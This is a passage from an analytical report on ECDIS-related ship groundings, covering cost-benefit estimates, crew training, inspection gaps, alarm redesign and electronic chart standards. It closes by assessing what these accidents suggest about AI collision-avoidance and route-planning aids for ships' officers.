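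| Ship | Modelled groundings per ship-year | Recorded groundings per ship-year | DNV's benefit | Benefit at the recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tanker | 0.070 | 0.0064 | $396,000 | About $36,000 |
| Small tanker | 0.120 | 0.0064 | $175,000 | About $9,000 |
| Bulk carrier | 0.032 | 0.016 | $295,000 | About $148,000 |

At the recorded grounding rates, only the bulk carrier's ECDIS would pay for itself. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the database, which misses many minor groundings and averages over the whole world, whereas they had modelled particular routes. The difference in routes is a good explanation for the small tanker, which worked along the difficult Norwegian coast and into the Baltic. The missing groundings do less to justify the cost of ECDIS, because a grounding too minor to report usually costs little.

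*ECDIS and ENC Coverage* (Vanem, Eide and colleagues, 2008) updated the forecast for the IMO's debate on making ECDIS compulsory. It replaced the assumption of complete chart coverage with the actual coverage on eleven routes, which ranged from 49% to 100%. It predicted 19% to 38% fewer groundings, depending on the route, and a reduction of at least 30% on every route by 2012 as more charts appeared.

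They also predicted that ECDIS would prevent an average of 0.011 groundings per ship-year, or about one a year for every 91 ships. Yet their graph of recorded groundings from 1980 to 2005 stays below 0.007 per ship-year. ECDIS can't prevent more groundings than would happen without it, so either most groundings were missing from the database or the model's estimate was too high. The percentage may still be about right, because an error in the overall rate affects the estimates for ships with and without ECDIS alike.

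*Worldwide and Routespecific Coverage of Electronic Navigational Charts* lists other assessments, including ones for large passenger ships and gas carriers, that also found ECDIS worth its cost. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DNV adapted its model for tankers and bulk carriers from the one for passenger ships and kept many of the probabilities. A mistake in the original model could easily have carried over.

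### What would test the forecast

Counting "ECDIS-assisted groundings" can't test whether ECDIS prevents as many groundings as predicted, because the count would rise as ships switched from paper even if the prediction were exactly right. Suppose 10,000 ships with paper charts have 64 groundings a year, and switching them all to ECDIS prevents 36% of those. About 41 groundings remain, all on ships with ECDIS. If poor settings are common across the fleet, investigators will find them on many of those 41 ships, including some where the settings didn't contribute to the grounding. There will be no reports on the 23 groundings that ECDIS prevented.

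A fair test would compare grounding rates before and after ships adopted ECDIS. The requirement was phased in, so researchers could compare ships that had to carry it with similar ships that didn't yet. They would need to allow for changes in traffic, routes and reporting, and to know when each ship began to navigate by ECDIS, because some owners adopted it years early or without being required to.

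On present evidence, ECDIS probably prevents more groundings than it causes. Its live position display removes a weakness of paper charts, and its users overwhelmingly think it makes them safer. The size of the benefit is much less certain. A reduction in groundings of about a third is a reasonable estimate for trained crews with good charts, but observations of ships suggest that many crews benefit from the live position but get little help from the alarms.

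## What training, inspection and redesign changed

After CFL Performer ran aground in 2008, investigators asked for compulsory ECDIS training, which officers now have to take. Since then, some companies have changed their audits, ECDIS sounds alarms for fewer dangers, and a more detailed kind of electronic chart has begun to appear. Nobody seems to have compared grounding rates before and after any of these changes. The evidence on their effects comes from later accidents, knowledge tests and what officers told British and Danish investigators in 2018.

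### Generic and type-specific courses

STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, sets the minimum skills for ships' officers. In 2010 governments amended it to require deck officers on ships with ECDIS to be competent in using it, and the amendments took effect in January 2012. Officers usually take a generic course that follows an IMO model syllabus and covers what all makes have in common. The course typically lasts 40 hours.

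Officers learn the particular system on board separately, through type-specific training or familiarisation. STCW is vaguer about this, requiring only that officers get "a reasonable opportunity" to become familiar with the ship's equipment before starting their duties. DMAIB found that some officers had signed a checklist after barely touching the ECDIS, while others had trained in a bridge simulator. The countries that register ships disagreed about which methods were acceptable.

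The argument for more type-specific training is that makers' systems differ too much for a general course to cover. On Ovit, for instance, the officers misread a "no alarms" message specific to their model. *ECDIS challenges for the navigator* asks whether such differences call for a review of training. But an officer who often changes ships would need a new course each time, which DMAIB considered impractical. Few of the officers it interviewed had found it hard to switch between makes.

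Both kinds of course can also fail to teach the skill officers need most. According to DMAIB, courses focused more on what each function does than on when to use it. An officer could learn where to enter a cross-track distance (XTD) limit without learning how to choose one for a narrow strait.

### Kaami, 2020: two trained officers

Kaami, a 90 m cargo ship, was sailing from Drogheda in Ireland to Slite in Sweden with a cargo of fuel made from commercial waste. At 0141 on 23 March 2020 it ran onto a charted rock in the Little Minch, a strait off western Scotland. A helicopter rescued the crew of eight. Salvors refloated the ship six weeks later, but it was beyond economic repair.

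The master and the chief officer had both taken a generic course. They had also recently completed a computer-based course on their own model, a JRC JAN 2000, and passed an online test. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) describes how they had left the system set up:

| Feature | What investigators found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | 5 m, with a draught of 5.4 m | Ship could run aground in "safe" water |
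| Look-ahead zone | Off | No advance warning of the contour |
| Buzzers | All at zero | Every alarm silent |
| Automatic route check | Off | Planner had to request a check |
| Display | All chart information switched on | Clutter could hide a rock when zoomed out |

The crew hadn't changed the contour since joining the ship a month earlier. The master had noticed that the screen showed too much information but wasn't confident enough to change the display. For the previous six years he had sailed with a second officer who planned the voyages, so he had mostly checked other people's plans.

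On Kaami the master planned every voyage because the chief officer was busy with cargo in port. Nobody checked his route. The company had written its procedures for the chief officer to plan and the master to approve, with no instructions for when the master did the planning. The chief officer didn't think it was his place to check the master's work.

When investigators ran the route check, it listed 479 errors for the whole voyage but only 15 for the leg where the ship grounded. Those 15 included two isolated dangers and a crossing of the safety contour. Muros's second officer had closed an even longer list. Kaami's master apparently never looked at such a list, although MAIB couldn't tell from the ECDIS itself whether anyone had run the check.

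About six minutes before the grounding, a fishing vessel radioed that Kaami was heading into "shoal waters". The chief officer assumed the warning was about some islands 7 nautical miles ahead. He told the caller he would alter course in a few minutes, then made the planned 10° turn, which put the ship on the rock.

If the look-ahead zone had been on, the ECDIS would have raised an alarm three minutes before the ship crossed the contour, even with the settings already entered. At 10.6 knots, that is about half a nautical mile. The chief officer had already misunderstood a warning that gave him more time, so an alarm might not have saved the ship. But an ECDIS alarm also highlights the danger on the chart, which would have made the danger much harder to confuse with islands 7 miles away.

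Poor training was only part of the cause. The chief officer had slept for only about three hours before his watch, and MAIB thought it highly likely that he was fatigued. The lookout had received no introduction to the bridge equipment and contributed little. With a third navigating officer, somebody would probably have had time to check the route. After a 2004 study and again after a 2013 grounding, MAIB had sought international support for a minimum of two watchkeeping officers besides the master, without success.

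### What later groundings show about training

Once every officer on ECDIS ships has to take a course, any ECDIS ship that runs aground will have a trained crew, even if the courses prevent most accidents. These groundings therefore can't show that training doesn't prevent accidents, but they can show how reliable a certificate is as evidence of a particular officer's competence.

The evidence on training is fairly discouraging. Muros's second officer knew her system well and had understandable reasons to distrust the route check. Kaami's officers were closer to those on CFL Performer, who had no training and didn't understand the safety functions. *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021), MAIB's summary of the case, concludes that neither of the crew's courses gave them the skills to use the ECDIS safely.

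More type-specific training might have taught the crew to switch on the look-ahead zone. Setting the safety contour too shallow was a more basic mistake, because a safety contour means the same thing on every make of chart system. Setting it correctly also required calculating the clearance under the keel, but nobody had done this and the company had provided no method for it.

Officers also forget what they learn, especially about features they don't use regularly, according to John Southam of NorthStandard, the insurer that tests their knowledge of ECDIS (ADMIRALTY, 2026). Safety settings are an example, since many crews enter them once and leave them alone. Refresher training should help. One ferry officer told the British and Danish investigators that his company repeated its familiarisation checklist every six months, which he thought was a good idea.

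Most of the expert users in DMAIB's study came from companies with thorough in-house training. But some of these companies had also given route planning to more senior officers and developed their own procedures, so training may not fully explain the users' expertise.

### Why inspectors miss the settings

Kaami passed an internal audit a month before it grounded. The auditor's list included voyage planning and ECDIS use, and he found nothing wrong with either. He had commanded similar ships but had never used an ECDIS as the main means of navigation, and he had taken neither kind of ECDIS course. His checklist didn't mention the safety contour or the look-ahead zone, so it couldn't make up for his inexperience.

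The company had found similar problems in an earlier audit, and in 2016 it sent its ships a memorandum about clearance in shallow water, safety depth settings and off-course alarms. But it never added these points to its permanent procedures or audit checklist. Kaami's officers joined later, so the earlier findings apparently did little to help them.

Government inspections had a similar weakness. In 2017 inspectors in many ports ran a joint campaign on navigational safety. One question was whether the ECDIS had up-to-date charts for the voyage and a suitable backup. Guidance for these inspectors from the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) explains how to check the system's approval, charts, software version and backup. It also describes a report that newer systems can produce, which shows whether each chart is up to date.

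These checks are quick and give clear results, and they are useful because an old chart or an obsolete display can hide a danger. But none of them would reveal a contour set shallower than the ship's draught or a buzzer set to zero, and an inspector can complete all four without knowing how to find those settings.

Inspectors' demand for written evidence can also affect what officers do. Some seafarers complained to the British and Danish investigators that inspectors wanted to see positions plotted on the ECDIS and wouldn't always accept a radar overlay instead. The overlay shows at a glance whether the radar coastline matches the chart, so it may be the better check on a busy watch, but it leaves less for an inspector to examine afterwards.

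After Kaami, MAIB recommended that the company:

- use auditors with enough training and experience of ECDIS, and hire an independent navigational auditor until its own staff were ready;
- confirm that every ship in the fleet had correct contours and alert limits;
- require a second navigating officer to check any route that the master had planned.

The company introduced a planning form that requires two checks, and its office can now ask a ship for images of its ECDIS at any time. The images are probably the more valuable change because they show the actual settings, but they can't show whether an officer understands those settings or whether the speaker works.

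Tanker inspections have moved in a similar direction. In September 2024 OCIMF, the oil companies' association, introduced SIRE 2.0, a new version of its inspection programme in which inspectors assess people's performance separately from equipment and procedures. Having an officer demonstrate the route check is a better test than only asking for a certificate, though the result still depends on whether the inspector can recognise a bad answer.

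### Which alarms changed

In 2012 the IHO reviewed its standards because some ECDIS were working incorrectly, and found that makers had interpreted the same rules differently. It published a new edition of its display rules, Presentation Library 4.0, in September 2014. The IEC published the matching test standard, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2015), in August 2015. The previous display rules were valid only until 31 August 2017, so older systems needed an upgrade.

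The main change to alarms concerned rocks, wrecks and obstructions. IMO's standard had required only an indication for these, but the old display rules had merged them with the safety contour, so they set off the contour alarm. The new rules separated them again. IMO's 2022 standards then lowered the priority of three other alarms:

| Condition | Before | After | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
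| Rock, wreck or obstruction | Alarm | Indication, often silent | IHO display rules, 2014 |
| Position lost, critical point ahead, or different reference grid | Alarm | Warning | IMO standards, 2022 |
| Crossing the safety contour | Alarm | Alarm | None |
| Leaving the planned route | Alarm | Alarm | None |

The terms "alarm" and "warning" belong to bridge alert management, a set of IMO rules from 2010 that ranks alerts from all the equipment on the bridge. ADMIRALTY (2026) explains the levels in a guide for navigators. An alarm needs immediate action, flashes red and sounds every 7 to 10 seconds. A warning needs immediate attention but may not need immediate action, and sounds at intervals of 15 seconds to 5 minutes. A caution is a silent yellow message. The emergency alarm ranks above all three and is used for events such as a fire.

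Ranking alerts should help an officer deal with the most urgent one first, but it involves some difficult choices. Losing the satellite position may rank only as a warning in the open sea, yet Marco Polo hit a shoal about three hours after losing its position. A silent indication for a rock is less distracting in a harbour, but an officer alone on watch at night could miss it more easily.

The changes did not affect the safety contour alarm, so a ship that needs 10.5 m of water still gets an alarm at the 20 m contour if the chart has no contour between those depths. The same guide's claim that something "genuinely requires attention" when a modern ECDIS sounds an alarm is therefore too optimistic.

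The new display rules don't seem to have given officers much relief from alerts. When British and Danish investigators began visiting ships in February 2018, five months after the deadline for the rules, too many alerts was still the most common annoyance. DMAIB accepted that the revision had reduced the number of alarms "to some degree" but didn't count them before and after. Some older systems ran so badly with the new software that their owners had to replace them.

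The new ranking hasn't cleared up the confusion either. In NorthStandard's assessments, half of bridge team members couldn't identify the conditions that trigger an alarm on their own system, according to ADMIRALTY.

### What S-100 would change

S-100 is the IHO's framework for the next generation of electronic charts. It includes a new chart format (S-101) and separate layers for detailed depths (S-102) and water levels. Ships have been able to install an ECDIS built for these charts since 1 January 2026. Under the IMO's 2022 standards, any ECDIS installed on or after 1 January 2029 must support them.

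Ships with older equipment don't have to replace it on either date. Under the rules quoted by the IHO, an ECDIS only has to meet the performance standards in force when it was installed. Many ships could therefore keep their present system well into the 2030s.

Adoption still looks limited. In July 2026 ADMIRALTY was describing the benefits of S-101 in the future tense, and expected better-targeted alerts "over time".

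The difficulty voyage planners mentioned most often in the 2018 interviews was using the safety contour to separate safe water from unsafe. The depth layer stores depths on a fine grid, which would address this by letting the ECDIS draw a safety contour at whatever depth the officer entered. On Commodore Clipper, a contour at 6.3 m instead of 10 m would have shown a usable channel and marked the 5.2 m shoal as unsafe.

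Live tide data would then move that line as the water rose and fell. The ferry needed 7.2 m of water, so its line would have been at:

*charted depth needed near low water = 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3 m*

*charted depth needed at high water = 7.2 − 9.9 = −2.7 m*

A rock with a negative charted depth is above water at the lowest tides. At high water that evening, the ECDIS would have treated a rock that dries by up to 2.7 m as safe to cross. The arithmetic is right, but few masters would rely on it without a large allowance for errors in tide, survey and squat.

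Finer contours would also remove some accidental protection. Suppose a ship needs 9 m, but the officer forgets 1 m of squat and enters 8 m. On a chart with contours at 5 m and 10 m, the ECDIS uses 10 m and the mistake does no harm. With finer contours, it would draw the line at 8 m, and the ship could cross into water that is too shallow for it. Kaami's crew could have made the same mistake on the new charts, and the ECDIS would then have drawn a precise line at the wrong depth.

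The new format can't improve an old survey either. A finer grid made from 1967 soundings would still have put Nova Cura's reef in the wrong place. DMAIB expected poor depth data to persist in some areas for many years. It also suggested that the system could account for survey quality when drawing the line, which would restore some of the lost margin.

Finally, a finer contour wouldn't have stopped Commodore Clipper's false alarms, because even its narrowest look-ahead zone was wider than the safe water.

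### Should officers be able to turn the safeguards off?

Kaami's ECDIS was certified as complying with the international rules, which require an alarm before a ship crosses its safety contour. But the crew could sail with that alarm inactive by leaving a box unticked. MAIB concluded that the combination of settings had disabled the mandatory alarm.

The case for locking safety functions such as the look-ahead zone is that the officer most likely to leave them off is also the least likely to notice. Training and audits failed to catch this three times on Kaami. Locking is technically possible, since some makers already prevent users from turning off the look-ahead zone. The problem extends beyond these ships: MAIB's *BBC Marmara report and safety flyer published* (2023) announced a flyer about accidents in which somebody had circumvented navigational safeguards.

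The argument for leaving the decision to the master is that a safeguard can become a hazard in some places, as constant alarms do in a harbour approach. DMAIB argued that designers had automated these alarms because they could, without fully testing them in such conditions. It wanted IMO to specify goals instead of prescribing features, partly because mandatory functions can cause problems in situations they don't suit.

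Locking settings can also fail. When software wouldn't let crews mute the alarms, some disconnected the sounder, which silenced the alarms in the open sea as well. On Muros, a password protected the unsafe settings, so the officers couldn't easily have corrected them.

An ECDIS that refused any safety contour shallower than the ship's draught would have caught Kaami's 5 m setting, but it would also reject some safe settings, because a ship can cross charted depths shallower than its draught when there is enough tide. A better design would ask for the draught, squat, margin and tide, then show the officer why 5 m is too little.

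The same approach could work for sound. An officer could mute the depth alarm for 30 minutes in a harbour approach, with a clear message on the screen, and the sound would then return automatically. The master would keep control where the alarms are most distracting, and nobody would have to remember to turn them back on for the night watch. This would also remove Condor's reason for leaving Commodore Clipper's alarms silent all the way across the Channel, provided that officers could mute them without taking the ECDIS out of navigation mode.

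There is little reason to let an officer turn off the look-ahead zone for a whole voyage, or to let a ship leave port with every buzzer set to zero. Locking these settings would be worth the occasional inconvenience, but only if makers also reduce the false alarms that lead crews to disconnect the speaker.

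## Which lessons carry over to AI collision-avoidance aids

An ECDIS warns of a danger and leaves the officer to decide what to do. An AI collision-avoidance aid also recommends an action, such as turning 30° to starboard, while the officer stays in charge. No accident investigator seems to have published a report on a case involving such an aid. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the aids are safe, partly because reports take time. The one on the Marco Polo grounding came out more than a year after the accident. For now, any comparison with the ECDIS groundings has to be based on how the aids work and how people have used them in experiments.

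### How an aid arrives at its advice

Designs differ, but a typical aid goes through six steps:

1. It detects nearby ships from radar echoes, camera images and AIS broadcasts. For the images it uses a learned detector, a program that has learned from many example pictures what a vessel looks like.
2. It tracks each ship by linking one detection to the next, which gives an estimate of the ship's course and speed.
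3. It calculates how close the ship will come (CPA) and how soon (TCPA).
4. It compares both figures with limits that the designer or the officer has set.
5. If the ship is inside the limits, it applies the collision regulations to work out what kind of encounter this is and who should give way.
6. It recommends a change of course or speed, or none.

*FURIOUS*, a paper on assessing collision risk, divides research in this field into detecting conflicts and resolving them, which roughly matches the first four steps and the last two. Steps 3 and 4 involve no AI. An ordinary ship's radar does the same calculation:

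*TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²*

*CPA = |r + v × TCPA|*

Here *r* is the other ship's position relative to one's own, and *v* is its relative velocity. Suppose a ship is heading north at 10 knots, and another is heading south at 10 knots, 4.0 nautical miles ahead and 0.6 miles to the right. Then *r* = (0.6, 4.0) miles and *v* = (0, −20) knots:

*r·v = 0.6 × 0 + 4.0 × (−20) = −80*

*TCPA = 80 / 400 = 0.2 hours = 12 minutes*

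*CPA = |(0.6, 4.0) + 0.2 × (0, −20)| = |(0.6, 0)| = 0.6 miles*

The aid raises an alert if its CPA limit is 1 mile and its time limit is at least 12 minutes, but not if its CPA limit is 0.5 miles.

The limit can also affect which rule applies. At 0.5 miles there is no risk of collision as far as the aid is concerned, so nobody has to turn. At 1 mile the aid may treat the same two ships as meeting head-on, and the regulations then tell both to turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. But the other ship is already to starboard, so the turn takes the first ship across its path. If the turns happen at once and both ships keep their speed, the results are:

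| Own ship | Other ship | CPA |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 0.60 miles |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Holds course | 0.46 miles |
| Turns 30° to port | Holds course | 1.61 miles |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Turns 30° to starboard | 1.48 miles |
| Turns 30° to port | Turns 30° to starboard | 0.60 miles |

The turn that the regulations call for works well if both ships make it but makes things worse if only one does. The turn to port looks best only if the other officer does nothing. A collision-avoidance aid therefore has to predict what another crew will do, while an ECDIS does not need such predictions to warn of fixed hazards such as rocks.

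*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses between such turns. It takes a set of possible changes to course and speed, predicts where each would take the ship, and adds up seven penalties for each. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every five seconds. One penalty is for the risk of collision. The others are mainly for breaking the collision regulations, leaving the planned course or speed, and departing from the previous decision.

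Other designs use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The aid in *Navigation-GPT* (2025) raises a risk alert, identifies the type of encounter and gives advice as text.

### Limits and nuisance alerts

The CPA limit serves much the same purpose as the safety contour on an ECDIS. If it is too small, the aid gives no alert for ships that pass uncomfortably close, and if it is too large, the aid gives alerts for ships that pose no danger. An officer can easily leave the limit at its default for a whole voyage, as Ovit's officers did with their 30 m safety contour.

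An officer can calculate the safety contour a ship needs, but no equivalent calculation exists for the CPA limit. Terms in the collision regulations such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), so whoever designs or sets up the aid has to pick a number. In one simulated emergency, the aid in *Navigation-GPT* avoided a collision by passing 0.16 miles (about 300 m) from the other ship. The paper counts this as a success, but it would be too close under either limit in the example above.

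One advantage of the aid is that it can use a CPA limit of 0.7 miles exactly as the officer entered it, whereas an ECDIS has to round the safety contour to a depth line on the chart. But a planner like the one Jose and colleagues used also has to weigh a wide pass against staying on the route. The weights it gives these two goals can change the advice as much as the CPA limit can, and a settings page that shows the limit may well leave out the weights.

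A 1-mile limit that suits the open sea would produce frequent alerts in a busy strait. Officers would have the same reason as Commodore Clipper's crew to turn the sound off. A contour alarm often sounds in safe water because the chart is coarse, whereas a traffic alert often sounds because the other ship really is close, even though the officer is already dealing with it.

An aid has better ways to reduce unnecessary alerts. It can rank ships by risk, predict that a ferry is about to turn towards its berth, and drop the alert for a ship the officer has already dealt with. But each of these filters creates a new way to miss a danger. The ferry may not turn, for example. An aid that lets officers dismiss a ship for good would also make it easier to repeat the mistake that the coastguard's trainee made with Ovit.

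The timing of an alert also affects how officers receive it. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) studied how 26 people with varying experience at sea trusted an automated ship that had to avoid a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust grew during the routine part of the passage, fell sharply while the system chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. Very early or very late manoeuvres lowered trust. This is a problem for large ships, which need to turn early because they respond slowly. An officer who finds early recommendations overcautious may start to ignore the aid, for much the same reason that officers shorten the look-ahead zone.

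### When the aid is silent

If the aid raises no alert about the ship in the example, the limit may be 0.5 miles, but the detector may also have missed the ship in the sun's glare, the tracker may have confused it with another, or somebody may have turned off the sound. The officer can't tell from the silence which of these happened. The third officer of CSL Thames had the same problem.

A wrong safety contour is easier to find afterwards, though, than a weakness in a learned detector. The contour is visible on the settings page, and an auditor with the right checklist could have found Kaami's error in a minute. No setting shows that a detector misses, for example, small wooden boats in low sun, because what it can recognise depends on many learned values that nobody on board could interpret. A successful test in harbour shows only that it recognised those boats in that light. An inspector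 could therefore find every setting correct and approve an aid that is bad at detecting the local fishing fleet.

But the officer can check for a missed boat more easily than for a missed shoal. Shoals are usually under water, so an officer who doubts the ECDIS needs a chart, an echo sounder or a landmark, while a boat is usually visible from the window or on the radar. A designer can make this check easier by listing the ships that the aid has detected, as Jose and colleagues did in their display. An officer who can see five ships but finds only four on the list then knows that the aid has missed one.

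The officer has to keep a lookout, but at night both the officer and the camera may miss a small boat without lights. If the boat is wooden, it may also give a poor radar echo.

### Turns that ignore the depth

The third officer of CSL Thames turned away from two vessels and towards a rock. An aid using the planner that Jose and colleagues tested could recommend a turn like that, because none of the planner's seven cost terms concerns water depth. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers used only traffic situations without grounding hazards and gave the planner perfect knowledge of where the other ships were. Those choices are reasonable for a first test of a display, but they exclude the kind of hazard that CSL Thames turned towards.

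Explaining the advice wouldn't reveal that it ignores depth. The display compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original course and one alternative, then shows the criterion on which the proposed manoeuvre gains the most, such as a wider pass. Depth isn't one of the criteria, so an officer could read a clear and correct reason for a turn into shallow water.

Some designers have included depth in these aids. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested officers with a system for avoiding both collisions and groundings. The planner adds its penalties together, so one for shallow water could be included without much trouble.

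The aid would then need a depth limit and would have the same problems as the ECDIS. If it used the ECDIS safety contour, a ship that needs 10.5 m of water might have to stay outside the 20 m line. In a strait, the aid might find no acceptable turn, or might move the ship closer to traffic to avoid water that was actually deep enough. With Kaami's 5 m contour, it could recommend a turn into water too shallow for the ship. The officer might then make that turn because the aid recommended it, whereas an ECDIS with the same setting would only fail to stop the officer from making it.

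### When a sensor is wrong

In the worked example, the other ship has no sideways motion relative to your own. If the tracker wrongly estimates a sideways speed of 1 knot, the calculated CPA changes from 0.6 miles to 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the direction. A CPA of 0.4 miles is inside a 0.5-mile limit, and 0.8 is well outside it. A small tracking error can therefore matter as much as a badly chosen limit.

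*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), from Newcastle University, tested whether seafarers would notice a sensor that fails quietly. The participants were 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least a year at sea. Each kept watch for 30 minutes in a bridge simulator, doing some paperwork while the ship ran on autopilot. After 12.5 minutes the gyrocompass began to drift. The ship turned to port by 1° a minute, while the faulty compass still showed the original heading. At 25 minutes an alarm sounded because the ship had left its track.

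Only 18 of the 60 participants noticed the fault. Nine noticed it before the alarm, and the alarm prompted only nine of the other 51 to notice it in the five minutes that remained. Other alarms had been sounding every five minutes to imitate a normal bridge, and the researchers thought alarm fatigue was partly to blame. Only three participants diagnosed the fault correctly.

The simulator had no collision-avoidance aid, but the same fault would affect one. A tracker that combined radar bearings with this compass would show a ship 4 miles away with a false sideways motion of 0.07 miles a minute, or about 4 knots. That is four times the error that shifted the CPA by 0.2 miles in the example. If most officers don't notice that their own ship is turning, few are likely to notice that the aid shows the wrong course for another ship.

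In the experiment, half of the participants first watched a five-minute video about situational awareness, automation bias and complacency, and the other half watched one about autopilots, ECDIS and radar. In the first group 15 of 30 noticed the fault, against 3 of 30 in the second. This is a large effect for a five-minute video, and it fits the complaint that ECDIS courses teach functions at the expense of judgement. But the participants watched the video immediately before the exercise, and a video about trusting automation too much is a fairly strong hint that the automation is about to fail. An officer who saw it six months earlier might do no better than the second group.

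An aid with several sensors should be able to detect some faults by itself, as long as the readings it compares depend on different instruments. Royal Majesty's autopilot compared readings that depended on the same ones. AIS positions depend on satellites and radar doesn't, so the two should disagree if somebody is interfering with the satellite signals.

Suppose radar and AIS give positions 0.3 miles apart for the same ship, and the radar is right. An aid that averages them will display one symbol, 0.15 miles from the ship's true position. On an ordinary radar with AIS symbols, the officer would have seen two marks and known that something was wrong. Officers already trust AIS too much, and a single blended symbol would make this habit harder to break. The aid should show the discrepancy, even though this makes the screen messier.

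### What people do with the advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured how often people follow wrong advice. Psychology students steered a ship in a simplified game while an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it made mistakes.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
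|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong recommendations to turn | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Correct turn advice followed | 72% | 75% |
| Wrong turn advice followed | 68% | 57% |

In the first experiment, the students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. In the second, where the aid was wrong twice as often, they were better at telling the two apart. Different students took part and the experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that people check a more reliable aid less. Moll (2021), then the United Kingdom's chief inspector of marine accidents, made the same point about automation at sea in *Humans are still in charge*, drawing on the study of ECDIS use. This does not mean that a worse aid is safer, because on these figures the average student followed about 2.7 wrong recommendations in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second.

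The aid scored each turn on passing distance, efficiency and the collision regulations, and "wrong" advice meant the turn with the worse score. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed nearly three times as far from the other ship, on average, as those who rejected it. Some of those who rejected it presumably chose something worse. The experiments are good evidence that people go along with flawed advice, but they don't show that following it would cause collisions. Trained officers might also be much better at spotting flawed advice.

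Half the students in the second experiment saw a confidence rating of 65% to 80% beside each recommendation. The ratings were lower when the aid was more likely to be wrong, but students who saw them followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the ratings helped.

Telling students what the aid considers may have worked better. In the first experiment, the aid took the collision regulations into account, and the researchers told the students so. Students followed 72% of its turn recommendations, against 66% for an earlier version that ignored the regulations, but they followed fewer of the wrong ones (68% against 85%). The aid itself had also changed, so we can't attribute the improvement to the instructions alone. Still, a notice that the aid ignores depth would probably be more useful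 to an officer than a figure of 75%.

Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers videos of four traffic situations, with the planner's proposed manoeuvre and its explanation. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same situation, with two ships approaching head-on. Those officers wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision regulations. That may or may not have been wise, but it shows they weren't accepting the advice automatically.

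The four officers rated the explanations as useful, particularly in complicated traffic, but thought they added work. One said he paid them little attention in the simplest case because he could see the reason from the proposed track. By contrast, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes work by van de Merwe and colleagues, found that showing a system's reasoning affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Van de Merwe's experiment was much larger, with 34 navigators, but the two displays differed enough that both findings could be right.

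There is also a risk that explaining an aid's reasoning will make officers more passive. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers didn't improve every level of their awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Officers who can follow all of an aid's reasoning may feel less need to reason through the situation themselves.

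Seafarers seem to expect this. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, between December 2025 and April 2026. Respondents looked at pictures of one simple and one crowded encounter, first without help and then with an assistant's advice and reasons. The disadvantages they named included faulty sensors, satellite interference, and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

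Participants' trust in the assistant was about the same in both encounters, and most said the assistant hadn't changed what they meant to do. But it always gave the correct answer, and the participants had mostly found that answer already, so they had no reason to change their minds. The survey shows what seafarers worry about, but not what they would do with bad advice on a night watch.

### Would an aid have prevented the groundings?

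An AI collision-avoidance aid would probably have helped in some cases. CSL Thames is the best example, though it is also the best warning. An aid that calculated the closest point of approach along the planned route, not just for the present heading, could have shown the third officer before he turned that both vessels would pass clear. He would then have had no reason to leave the route, so the aid wouldn't have needed to know about the rock.

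Marco Polo is nearly as strong a case. A program that continually compared the radar coastline with the chart could have detected the position error long before the first impact. The crew might have dismissed this alarm as they had the earlier ones, but an alert that the radar shows land where the chart shows sea is much harder to mistake for a technical nuisance.

Crews also have good reason to want better advice about traffic. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the collision regulations were the largest contributing factor. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students who followed correct advice to turn passed almost twice as far from the other ship as those who rejected it. The students chose when to follow the advice, so it may not explain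 the whole gap, but it seems to have helped.

Better alarm filtering might have helped the crews who silenced their ECDIS because of the noise. A filter that calculated squat and tide could have shown Commodore Clipper's officers which shoals were a hazard that afternoon. But a filter that learned from the crew's behaviour would have been dangerous. It could have learned from safe crossings at higher tides that officers ignore depth alarms in the Little Russel, and suppressed those alarms at low water too.

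The benefit of using AI as a second lookout is harder to judge. On Ovit, a camera system that recognised buoys could have reported the lights that the cadet didn't mention. To make the chief officer understand the danger, it would probably also have had to match the lights to the chart and report that they marked the Varne Bank. Royal Majesty's second officer did nothing about the lookouts' reports, and might not have acted on another report either.

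An aid that tracked only other vessels would not have helped prevent the groundings of CFL Performer and Muros, whose officers had planned routes across a sandbank.

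## Which lessons carry over to AI route-planning aids

An automatic route planner with the right depth limit would probably have kept CFL Performer and Muros off Haisborough Sand, most of which is too shallow for either ship. But an officer usually has to enter that limit, and several of the crews in these accidents had entered a wrong one in their ECDIS.

Route-planning aids come in three overlapping kinds:

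- **Chart-based route generators** look for a short route through water that is deep enough. Riviera's *Safer ship navigation with AI* describes a commercial one, the Navi-Planner from Transas, which creates routes from ENCs and official chart corrections.
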